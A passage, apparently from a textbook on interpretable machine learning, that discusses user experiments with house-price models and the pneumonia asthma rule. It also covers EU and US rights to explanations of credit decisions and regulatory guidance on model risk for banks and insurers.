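Ten of the twelve flats were ordinary. The last two had one bedroom each, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price for the three-bathroom flat was $700,000 higher than it would have been with one bathroom. The predictions for both flats were much too high.

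The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere in the United States.

| Outcome | Groups compared | New York prices | Prices divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Visible two-input model against the other three | Visible model better | Visible model better |
| Reliance on ordinary flats | Visible two-input model against hidden eight-input model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
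| Error detection, flat with three bathrooms | Both visible models against both hidden ones | Visible models worse | Visible models worse |
| Stated trust | Visible two-input model against hidden eight-input model | Visible model 0.25 higher on a five-point scale | No significant difference |

People understood the small visible model better, in the sense that they could predict its output, but they didn't use it better. On ordinary flats, participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, but they would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions. Seeing a simple equation did not bring their own predictions closer to the model's. The researchers chose the size of the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

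A questionnaire is not enough to measure trust. In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the small visible model, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions than those of people with the hidden model.

The group without a model made the best estimates for the flat with two bathrooms. The model's high prediction apparently raised the other groups' estimates. Of these groups, those who could see the coefficients were farther from the true price than those who couldn't.

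### Why seeing the equation did not help

The cause of the mistake, "$350,000 per bathroom", was on the screen, and anyone who saw it could have asked whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the amount of information distracted people from the flat itself, and their other two experiments support this.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve flats before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Participants with a visible model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth, some participants also saw text pointing out unusual flats. People with a visible model were again worse at correcting the mistake if they didn't see the text, but this disadvantage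 nearly disappeared among those who did.

The third experiment also measured reliance in another way, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

An estate agent who first estimates 400, sees a prediction of 450 and settles on 425 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Unlike the gap between the prediction and the final estimate, this measure distinguishes people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. Weight of advice also did not differ meaningfully between the small visible model and the large hidden one.

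These results come from people with no special knowledge of the housing market. In the first two experiments, they received $2.50 regardless of their accuracy, so they had little reason to study an equation closely. The evidence on error detection comes from only two flats, one of which the researchers invented.

The experiments also tested linear models, not trees or rules. A small tree replaces the arithmetic with a few questions, but these experiments can't show whether that would leave people more attention for the flat or distract them in the same way.

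### Does a smaller model help?

The size of a linear equation mattered. Participants who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than those who saw none. They also deviated most from its predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary flats. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing their results, but found it in both of the first two experiments.

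One possible reason is that people who couldn't see the model developed a feel for its predictions during practice, while those given the long equation tried to calculate them and made mistakes. Even so, eight coefficients are few for this field. The linear surrogate in the previous section used 30 inputs, and one RuleFit model had 351 terms.

Experiments on trees and rules have mostly dealt with classification. When users compared the output of several tree and rule learners, they found the trees easier to understand. Length only partly explains how hard a model is to understand. If two rule models have the same total length, the one with a few long rules is harder to understand than the one with many short rules. Rules also become harder to understand as they involve more inputs and numbers.

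Piltaver and colleagues (2016) object in *What makes classification trees comprehensible* that learning programs usually measure comprehensibility by a model's size. This can produce models that are too simple to be accurate and no easier to understand. For example, the one-question tree for the eight houses predicts 260 for every house far from the station. A surveyor can follow the rule but may wonder why a house of 110 m² should cost no more than one of 50 m².

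People also find a model less comprehensible when it contradicts what they know about the subject. Their ratings of comprehensibility are therefore a doubtful measure of a model's value, because a rule that contradicts expert knowledge may be the one most worth reading.

### The asthma rule

The best-known example comes from a 1990s US project to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that needs only a few facts about the patient and that a physician can calculate on paper. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 hospital patients, about 11% of whom had died. The methods included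 a neural network, logistic regression (a linear equation whose result is converted into a probability) and a program that learned rules.

Rich Caruana, who took part in the project, later reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) that the program had learned a rule linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

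An accuracy test can't reveal this problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 20% would die if doctors sent them home. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%, and the test records match that prediction because they come from the same hospitals. Raising the prediction to 20% would make the model safer for deciding whom to send home, but would lower its measured accuracy.

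The team decided not to use the neural network on patients, although it was the most accurate model. They knew several ways to correct how it handled asthma, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. They preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them correct the error by changing one weight.

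Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model of the same kind as an EBM to the 14,199 records. Its 56 terms included the asthma effect, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

The curve for heart rate revealed a fault in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers investigated, they found no heart rates in that range in the records. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, so nobody could tell them apart.

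Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy in this case. The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. But this is a classification task, where additive models tend to lose less accuracy than in regression.

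### How strong is the evidence?

Neither the paper by Ambrosino and colleagues nor the 1997 comparison includes the asthma rule. The comparison lists asthma only as one of 46 inputs. Caruana reported the rule and the reaction to it in later accounts.

The medical explanation is also less certain than the 2015 paper implies. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors said the rule was probably a true pattern. Patients with asthma probably paid more attention to their breathing, sought help sooner, and went straight to hospital, possibly to intensive care. Faster arrival may therefore explain part of the effect, in addition to intensive care.

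These accounts also don't describe a test of whether the neural network had learned the pattern. The team inferred that it had because the rule learner had found the pattern in the same data. They could have tested this by switching the asthma input on and off for a sample of patients and comparing the network's predictions. But such a test only finds problems that someone thinks to look for, and the team thought of this one because they had seen the rule.

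Reading the rules did not reveal every pattern either. The program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team overlooked those patterns until they saw them in the additive model. Cooper and colleagues report that the rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 475 conditions. Nobody could simulate a model that long, but a doctor can still recognise a single alarming rule in it.

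Removing an alarming rule may not be enough. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strength of the rules on each side, so it could still classify an asthma patient as low-risk based on other rules. As Caruana warns, deleting asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem either. A model could, for example, pick up part of the same pattern from wheezing, which was also an input.

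The case can also be read as a lesson about data rather than models. The records covered only hospital patients, and the 1997 paper states that using them to choose patients for home treatment requires assuming that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A careful reader could have doubted this assumption without seeing any model, but the rule identified a specific group of patients for whom it was probably false.

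A reader can't tell from the rule alone whether the asthma pattern is a mistake, because that depends on what the model is for. An insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment should keep the pattern because it makes the forecast more accurate, but a hospital deciding whom to send home should not use it.

Caution also had a financial cost. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) tested a neural network on 686 patients from a second data set, which included people treated at home. The network would have sent 394 of them home, whereas doctors had sent 280. Five patients in each group died, had severe complications or needed intensive care. The researchers estimated that following the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States.

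However, 132 of the 394 patients had been in hospital. The estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home, which the asthma rule gives reason to doubt. A readable model would also have lost little accuracy here, at least compared with the neural network. The network had an AUC of 0.863 and the rule learner 0.851, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression reached only 0.774.

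### Whose trust becomes better founded?

The doctors in the pneumonia project and the participants who priced flats used visible models very differently. The doctors had years of medical experience and considered a rule at a project meeting, with no patient waiting for a decision. They were judging the model, and the team could change it. The participants had to price one flat after another, and they could depart from the equation's estimates but not change the equation.

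This suggests that transparency is most useful to developers, validators and domain experts who inspect a model before anyone uses it. Inspection may well lower their trust, as it did with the neural network, but that trust will be better founded. For people who use predictions case by case, the experiments with flats showed no sign that seeing the model's workings improves reliance, and some evidence that it makes mistakes harder to notice.

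The evidence about experts is weaker in one respect, because the pneumonia project had no comparison group. Nobody knows how many dangerous patterns the doctors overlooked, or how often experts would "correct" a pattern that was real and harmless. A better test would be to plant known errors in a model that predicts, say, insurance losses, and count how many of the errors underwriters find with and without access to the model's rules.

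Even experts looking for dangerous patterns need to see the terms that lower a model's prediction as well as those that raise it. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could examine them all, so the researchers sorted the terms separately for each patient and showed the six that raised the predicted risk most. A similar list for the pneumonia model would never include asthma, because in that model asthma lowers the predicted risk.

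A firm can show different people different views of the same model. Surveyors could examine the complete equation before the firm adopts it. The estate agents who use it every day could make their own estimate first, then see the prediction and a warning if the house is unusual. The third and fourth experiments support both measures, though only for amateurs pricing flats. They provide little evidence about people whose own house, loan or insurance premium depends on the prediction, since the participants had no stake in the flats.

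## What must be explained to a person affected by a prediction?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. She asked how the assessment had been produced, and her case led to the main European ruling on what people can find out about predictions that affect them.

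In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least if no human takes part in the decision and it has legal or similarly serious effects. The Court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score counts as such a decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. It thereby rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies a number and that the company receiving it, such as a phone company, makes the decision.

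### What the Court requires

Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer her score and added that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The score indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. The customer sued again, and the new court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed four things:

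- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

This list would completely describe the two-tree boosted model from earlier sections, but for an ensemble whose trees mix many inputs, the formula would run to thousands of lines.

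The Court took a different approach from the expert. A firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The right to an explanation is meant to help people use their other rights under the GDPR, which allows them to contest an automated decision and give their own view of it. They can't do either if they don't understand the decision. For the same reason, a firm can't use its model's complexity as an excuse.

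The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the firm used them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. They left it to the court in Vienna to decide whether this would be enough in her case.

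The Court objected to giving people a complex formula on its own, so formulas can still be useful as explanations. A lender that sent an applicant the three-rule list for the eight houses, with a sentence on how to read it, would probably come close to meeting the standard.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a firm that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. The expert had wanted the customer to receive a list of other people's scores so that she could check her own, and a judge might now have to look at such a list for her. The Court also held that an Austrian law, which generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, conflicts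 with the GDPR.

A person affected by a prediction may never see the model, but a judge can compare it with the explanation that person received. This check matters in the Austrian case because the information the agency gave the customer did not match the result. If the mismatch is confirmed, the agency must explain how it reached the actual result.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

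The GDPR right is weakest where a bank employee reads a model's output and then makes the decision, because the decision is not fully automated. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 86* page covers decisions that a firm or authority takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right.

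The list of high-risk uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt. Home and car insurance are not on the list.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples:

| Use of the model | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or a mortgage | Yes |
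| A credit agency's score that other firms use to decide on loans, housing or phone contracts | Yes |
| Predicting a group's annual medical costs to set its health insurance premium | Yes |
| Valuing only the asset that secures a loan | No |
| Deciding how much to pay on a health insurance claim | No |
| Monitoring borrowers' risk internally after granting the loans | No |

The third example is a regression model in the strict sense, since it predicts an amount of money. The fourth covers the models for the eight houses. If a bank refuses a mortgage because a model undervalues the house, the owner probably can't use Article 86 to find out why the model produced that value. The GDPR might still help if no human took part in the decision. The examples are not exhaustive, and the European Commission says it may update them.

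It is hard to tell when Article 86 takes effect. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union amended the Act, postponing the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of their developers and users. For credit and insurance, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86.

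The right in Article 86 has formally existed since August 2026. But the amended law applies to a high-risk system already in use before the December 2027 date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every credit model in use today falls into this group, so it seems nobody can rely on Article 86 against a lender before December 2027. Even after that, a bank that keeps its old model may remain exempt. It is unclear whether refitting a boosted model to new data each year would count as a significant change, since the design stays the same but every tree may be different.

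### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is older and requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though the applicant can't tell from it how long would have been enough.

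The commentary also describes two ways to select the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, much as a feature attribution does, but the averages come from different groups. The table shows an invented applicant who received 20 points for income and 30 for years in the same job.

| Compared with | Average for income | Average for years in job | Main reason for refusal |
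|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | 50 | Income (25 points below) |
| Applicants at or just above the pass mark | 30 | 45 | Years in job (15 points below) |

Either answer is acceptable under the commentary, although an applicant who wants to do better next time would learn more from the second.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2022), confirmed in May 2022 that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) adds in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau's sample form contains a checklist of common reasons, but under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), a lender may not tick the closest item if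 the real reason is something else.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave three grounds: it now issues guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on firms, it is cutting back its enforcement, and nobody has a strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

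The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. They no longer have the regulator's view of how that duty applies to complex models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A judge may find the documents' reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

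The form's checklist includes the value of the collateral, the asset that secures the loan. An applicant given this reason learns that the lender considered the house's value too low, but not why the model predicted that value.

### Four explanations for one house

Suppose a lender refinances a house only if a model values it at €400,000 or more. The owner of the 70 m² house near the station applies. All four models below lead to a refusal, but they differ in the information they give her to use.

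| Model | Value | Explanation | Smallest area that reaches 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-leaf tree | 340 | Within 1 km of a station, under 80 m² | 80 m² |
| Rule list | 340 | Rule 2: otherwise, if near, predict 340 | 80 m² |
| Model tree without smoothing | 380 | Near a station: 100 + 4 × 70 | 75 m² |
| Boosted model with two trees | 360 | 340 + 80 for distance − 60 for area | 80 m² |

The tree's path is exactly what the program computed, and it shows the owner which two facts to check. If the lender's records are wrong and the house has 82 m², the tree's prediction is 500 and she gets the loan. She can also object to the cut-off, because one square metre changes the prediction by 160,000 euros at 80 m² and has no effect anywhere else. But the path doesn't include the predicted value on the other side of the cut-off, so the lender has to add it.

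The matching rule is just as accurate, but on its own it includes only the house's closeness to a station, which is an advantage, and omits the floor area, which is why she was refused the loan. A lender that uses a rule list should therefore send the matching rule with all the rules above it, or at least state which of their conditions the applicant failed.

Of the four explanations, only the leaf equation gives enough information to work out what would change the result. Each square metre adds 4,000 euros, so the owner needs 5 m² more. This is correct only if the program uses the equation as printed. With M5's smoothing, the program would value the house at about 388,000 euros, and the owner would need just under 74 m² in total.

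The attribution is correct for the boosted model, and it identifies floor area as the problem. Another 5 m² would change nothing and another 10 m² would add 120, but the attribution might lead the owner to think that a slightly larger house would get a slightly higher value. If the lender compared her house only with the two small houses near the station, which the model values equally, the explanation would give a credit of 0 to both distance and area, which is true but gives her nothing to contest.

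A surrogate could give a worse explanation. The one-question surrogate for this boosted model, from the section on condensing ensembles, predicts 420 for every house near the station. If a lender used it to explain the refusal, the owner would receive a value high enough for the loan. The Austrian customer similarly received a very good score along with her refusal.

The lender can also avoid all these problems by rerunning the boosted model with 71 m², 72 m² and so on until the value passes 400. This takes ten extra predictions, gives an exact answer for any kind of model, and provides the kind of information the Court suggested. With many inputs, finding the smallest change across all of them can take far too long for a large ensemble, but an owner mostly needs to know about the few things she can change or that the lender may have recorded wrongly.

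### Do post-hoc explanations satisfy these duties?

Neither the Court nor the AI Act requires firms to use interpretable models. The dispute is about whether a firm with a complex model can meet its duties by explaining the model afterwards.

The phrase "actually applied" is the best argument for doubting that a surrogate or an attribution is an adequate explanation. A surrogate applies its own procedure, which may differ from the model's in the customer's case. An attribution comes from the model itself, but the firm chooses the method and the comparison group, and it benefits from an explanation that the customer won't challenge. As earlier sections described, a developer can even change a model so that its attributions hide an input's influence without changing any real prediction. A customer who receives only the explanation can't detect this.

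However, the Court explicitly accepted that people don't need the full algorithm. It wanted an explanation short enough for a layperson to understand, and any short account of a large model leaves something out. It suggested telling people what would have changed the result, which is a post-hoc explanation that works for any model. The American commentary goes further and lets lenders choose among several methods for selecting reasons.

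These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of post-hoc explanation. Rerunning the model with different inputs seems the safest choice for a firm with an ensemble, because it shows what the model does and a court can repeat the test. Attributions are harder to defend unless the firm also states the comparison behind them and checks that changing the factors it names would change the result. A surrogate on its own is the weakest choice, since the firm would have to show that the surrogate matches the model for the person affected.

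But a list of changes may also be too little. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let people tell whether someone has violated their rights. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who wrote in 2019: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." Suppose a credit model gives lower scores to people from certain neighbourhoods. Applicants have no reason to suspect this if they learn only that 200 euros more income would have been enough. If the model were a tree, an applicant's path through it would show any split on neighbourhood.

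BEUC also wants explanations under Article 86 to help people discover whether a firm used biased data, failed to validate its system or left out human oversight. It asks the EU for guidelines under which firms would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and give reasons for any refusal. It argues that the Court's interpretation of the GDPR also applies to the AI Act, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and serve similar purposes. This is plausible, but Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a court could read that more narrowly. BEUC advocates for consumers, so its paper describes what the law should achieve as much as what it already requires.

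Replacing an ensemble with a readable model would not meet all of these demands. The three-rule list shows exactly how a lender values a house, but it does not show whether the sales data were representative or whether an employee reviewed the refusal. Those facts concern how the lender built and used the model, so the lender has to document them separately.

### When the number is the decision

A prediction error changes a yes-or-no loan decision only if it moves the value across the limit, whereas every error changes a property tax bill. Suppose the annual tax is 1% of a house's value and the authority uses the four-leaf tree. The two large houses near the station sold for 460,000 and 540,000 euros, but the tree's prediction for both is 500,000. The first owner therefore pays 400 euros a year too much and the second 400 too little.

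The first owner can identify the cause from the tree. Her leaf contains every near house of at least 80 m², and she can argue that the owner of a 90 m² house should not pay the same as the owner of a 110 m² one. Knowing what would change the result is less useful to her, because she wants a fair value for the house as it is, not advice on making it smaller. She needs to know whether the recorded facts are correct and how the authority values similar houses.

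The assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, uses boosted trees to value homes in Chicago and its suburbs for property tax, and it publishes the code. Owners receive a notice listing their home's estimated market value and the characteristics on record, and they can appeal. An owner whose notice lists the wrong floor area has a clear argument regardless of which model the office uses.

Publishing the code lets outsiders test the model as a whole. Researchers can check, for example, whether it overvalues cheap homes compared with expensive ones, which was a major complaint about the county's earlier assessments. The code is much less useful to an owner who wants to know why her house was valued at 360,000 dollars and her neighbour's at 340,000. It describes how to build the trees, but the trees also depend on the sales data, and her home's value is the sum of contributions from hundreds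 of trees.

Publishing a model removes its secrecy but not its complexity, and either one makes a model a black box by Rudin's definition. The European Court's reasoning about formulas fits this case well, although EU law doesn't apply in Illinois, because an owner who has the complete algorithm still lacks a concise explanation of her own result.

The assessor could explain the valuation by rerunning the model with a corrected floor area, or by naming recent sales that the model treats as similar. The assessor can find such sales by counting how often another house ends up in the same leaf as the owner's. In the boosted model with two trees, the near houses of 90 and 110 m² fall in the same leaf in both trees, so each is the other's closest match. The owner of the smaller house can point out that her closest match is 20 m² larger and sold for 80,000 euros more. This is evidence about the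 value of her house, which is what an appeal is about, but it doesn't fully explain the model's figure of 480,000 euros, because the trees also learned from the other six sales.

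## What must a firm show a supervisor about its model?

A supervisor wants to know whether the whole model is sound, including for houses it has yet to value, while a homeowner appealing a valuation wants to know how the assessor arrived at one figure. Suppose all eight sales took place just before prices fell by 20%. Every owner could still trace her own value through the four-leaf tree, but the values would be 25% too high on average.

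A supervisor can also ask for evidence that customers never see, such as source code, training data and test results. This evidence can be long and technical, whereas the European Court wanted customers to receive a short explanation.

### Model risk at American banks

Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money because of decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued new guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

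The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. If a bank's managers decide never to lend more than 80% of a house's value, that rule is not a model. The three-rule list for the eight houses looks similar but appears to count as a model, because a program chose its rules by minimising squared error. A bank could still argue that three rules are too simple to count, because the definition now includes the word "complex", which was not in the 2011 version.

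The guidance clearly covers forests and boosted trees. It doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It is less clear whether the guidance covers the pretrained tabular models from the section on accuracy, because it doesn't define generative AI. These models output a prediction, as a forest does, which suggests that they are covered.

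A model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, so a 500-tree ensemble has more inherent risk than a four-leaf tree doing the same job. The bank also considers the model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much business it affects. A four-leaf tree that values the collateral for every mortgage may therefore deserve closer scrutiny than an ensemble that forecasts how much cash a few branches need.

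Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare predictions with what actually happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Conceptual soundness is hard to show for an ensemble. A validator can check a pricing formula derived from financial theory by checking the theory, but the splits in a forest are learned from the data. The regulators accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in such cases. They don't define interpretability measures. Feature attributions and surrogates presumably qualify, but they have the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

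The word "or" suggests that a bank could rely on benchmarking alone. A benchmark would be informative for the eight houses. The boosted model with two trees has an R² of 0.88 and the linear equation has 0.96, so a validator should ask what the trees add. However, benchmarking can't reveal a fault that all the models share. For example, the asthma pattern was in the pneumonia records, so any accurate model trained on them was likely to learn it.

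The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. The same principles apply to models a bank buys. The seller may withhold the code, but the bank should still understand the model's design and data, and monitor its results.

The guidance is not binding. Departing from it does not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, but supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models on the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

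### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" here is a new official name for artificial intelligence in general, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote to the framework that the April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic. A boosted model of loan losses therefore remains mainly under SR 26-2.

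The two documents treat complexity differently. Under the November framework, a bank may classify risk by the possible consequences of a failure, how much control the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same logic, a four-leaf tree that approves mortgages automatically could be riskier than a large ensemble that only suggests which valuations a surveyor should review.

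Explainability is still one of several factors that a bank may consider when it assesses a use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework. The framework, which creates no new requirements for banks, also states that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law.

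Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group also says that the OCC omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. A week earlier, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

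The objection about applicants is only partly convincing, because lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whatever the OCC tells its examiners. But examiners now have less written direction on fair lending than before. The withdrawn 1997 guidance had an appendix on compliance issues in credit scoring, while the April guidance, which covers most credit models, does not discuss fair lending.

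The other two objections concern wording. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC also says that boards and senior managers may set such a limit and assign responsibility for AI. These statements are compatible, but "may" is weaker than the duty Better Markets wants.

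### What insurers file for a linear model

Insurance pricing is a regression problem because an insurer predicts how much each customer will cost. In the United States, insurers file their rating plans, the rules for calculating premiums, with state regulators. Rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In 2021, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators cooperate, adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models. The NAIC (2025) reprints it in a draft manual for its own review staff.

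The white paper focuses on generalized linear models for car and home insurance. These models apply a function to the result of a linear equation. In a common version, the effects multiply. Suppose the basic expected loss is $300 a year, a house near a river has a factor of 1.5 and an old roof has a factor of 1.2. A house with both has an expected loss of $300 × 1.5 × 1.2 = $540. A regulator can see the 1.5 and ask whether flood claims justify it.

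Regulators also review significance tests. A p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least as large as the one observed if the input had no real effect. The white paper advises questioning p-values above 5%, though it accepts that business judgment can sometimes justify them. It also warns about inputs selected from a long list. If an insurer tests 1,000 useless inputs, about one will have a p-value of 0.1% or less by chance.

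The white paper describes linear models as more transparent than forests and neural networks, but harder to interpret than the older method of analysing one input at a time. It also notes that many state insurance departments have no actuaries on staff to review linear models.

### What a tree ensemble has to add

In *Random Forest Models*, Kloese (2021) described linear models as the industry standard but reported that some insurers were filing tree-based models, which the NAIC's review team had been assessing without official guidance. The NAIC provided that guidance for random forests and gradient boosting in *Appendix B-Trees* (2022).

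Both documents rank evidence by when a regulator needs it. Regulators need level 1 to begin a review and, for all but the most basic models, level 2 to continue it. They ask for level 3 if they still have concerns, and for level 4 if those concerns are serious. The lists are guidance, and a filing does not have to include every item.

| Evidence | Linear model | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each input | Coefficients and significance tests (level 1) | At least one plot per input (level 1) |
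| Rational explanation of each effect | Level 3 | Level 1 |
| Main settings | Type of distribution and conversion function (level 1) | Number and depth of trees, sampling, minimum leaf size and, for boosting, the learning rate (level 1) |
| Protection against overfitting | A description (level 2) | A description, with charts for training and test data (level 2) |
| Means of recalculating a prediction | The formula with all its coefficients (level 2) | Complete documentation of the trees (level 1) and 5 to 10 sample cases (level 2) |

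The biggest difference, in the second row, is that an insurer with an ensemble must explain at the start why each input should affect losses, while an insurer with a linear model must do so only if a regulator has doubts. In practice the gap may be smaller, because the comments in the tree appendix call for an explanation of the plots only for "variables of concern".

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) objected to such explanations when the white paper was still a draft. In *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, it argued that regulators have no legal basis for demanding that every rating factor be causal or intuitive. The adopted version of the white paper is milder. It says that proving causation is "neither practical nor expected", and that an input without a rational explanation may receive greater scrutiny but is not automatically excluded.

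The settings help a regulator judge whether an ensemble is larger than it needs to be. The NAIC prefers a model with fewer trees if it is about as accurate, considers a depth of eight or more extremely high, and describes learning rates of 0.20 or less as common. (The learning rate is the small factor by which boosting multiplies each tree's output.)

To check for overfitting, an insurer can use a lift chart. It sorts cases by predicted value, divides them into groups and compares the average prediction in each group with the average outcome. For the boosted model with two trees, the chart for the eight houses would contain these figures:

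| Group | Average prediction | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Far, small | 200 | 220 |
| Far, large | 320 | 300 |
| Near, small | 360 | 340 |
| Near, large | 480 | 500 |

The model puts the groups in the right order but misses each average by 20, because it has no interaction between distance and area. A tree with eight leaves would match every price in the training data, so only a second chart of other houses could show whether it had overfitted. Lift charts also hide errors that cancel out within a group. For example, the two large houses near the station cost 460 and 540, but the chart shows only their average.

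### Plots and complete documentation

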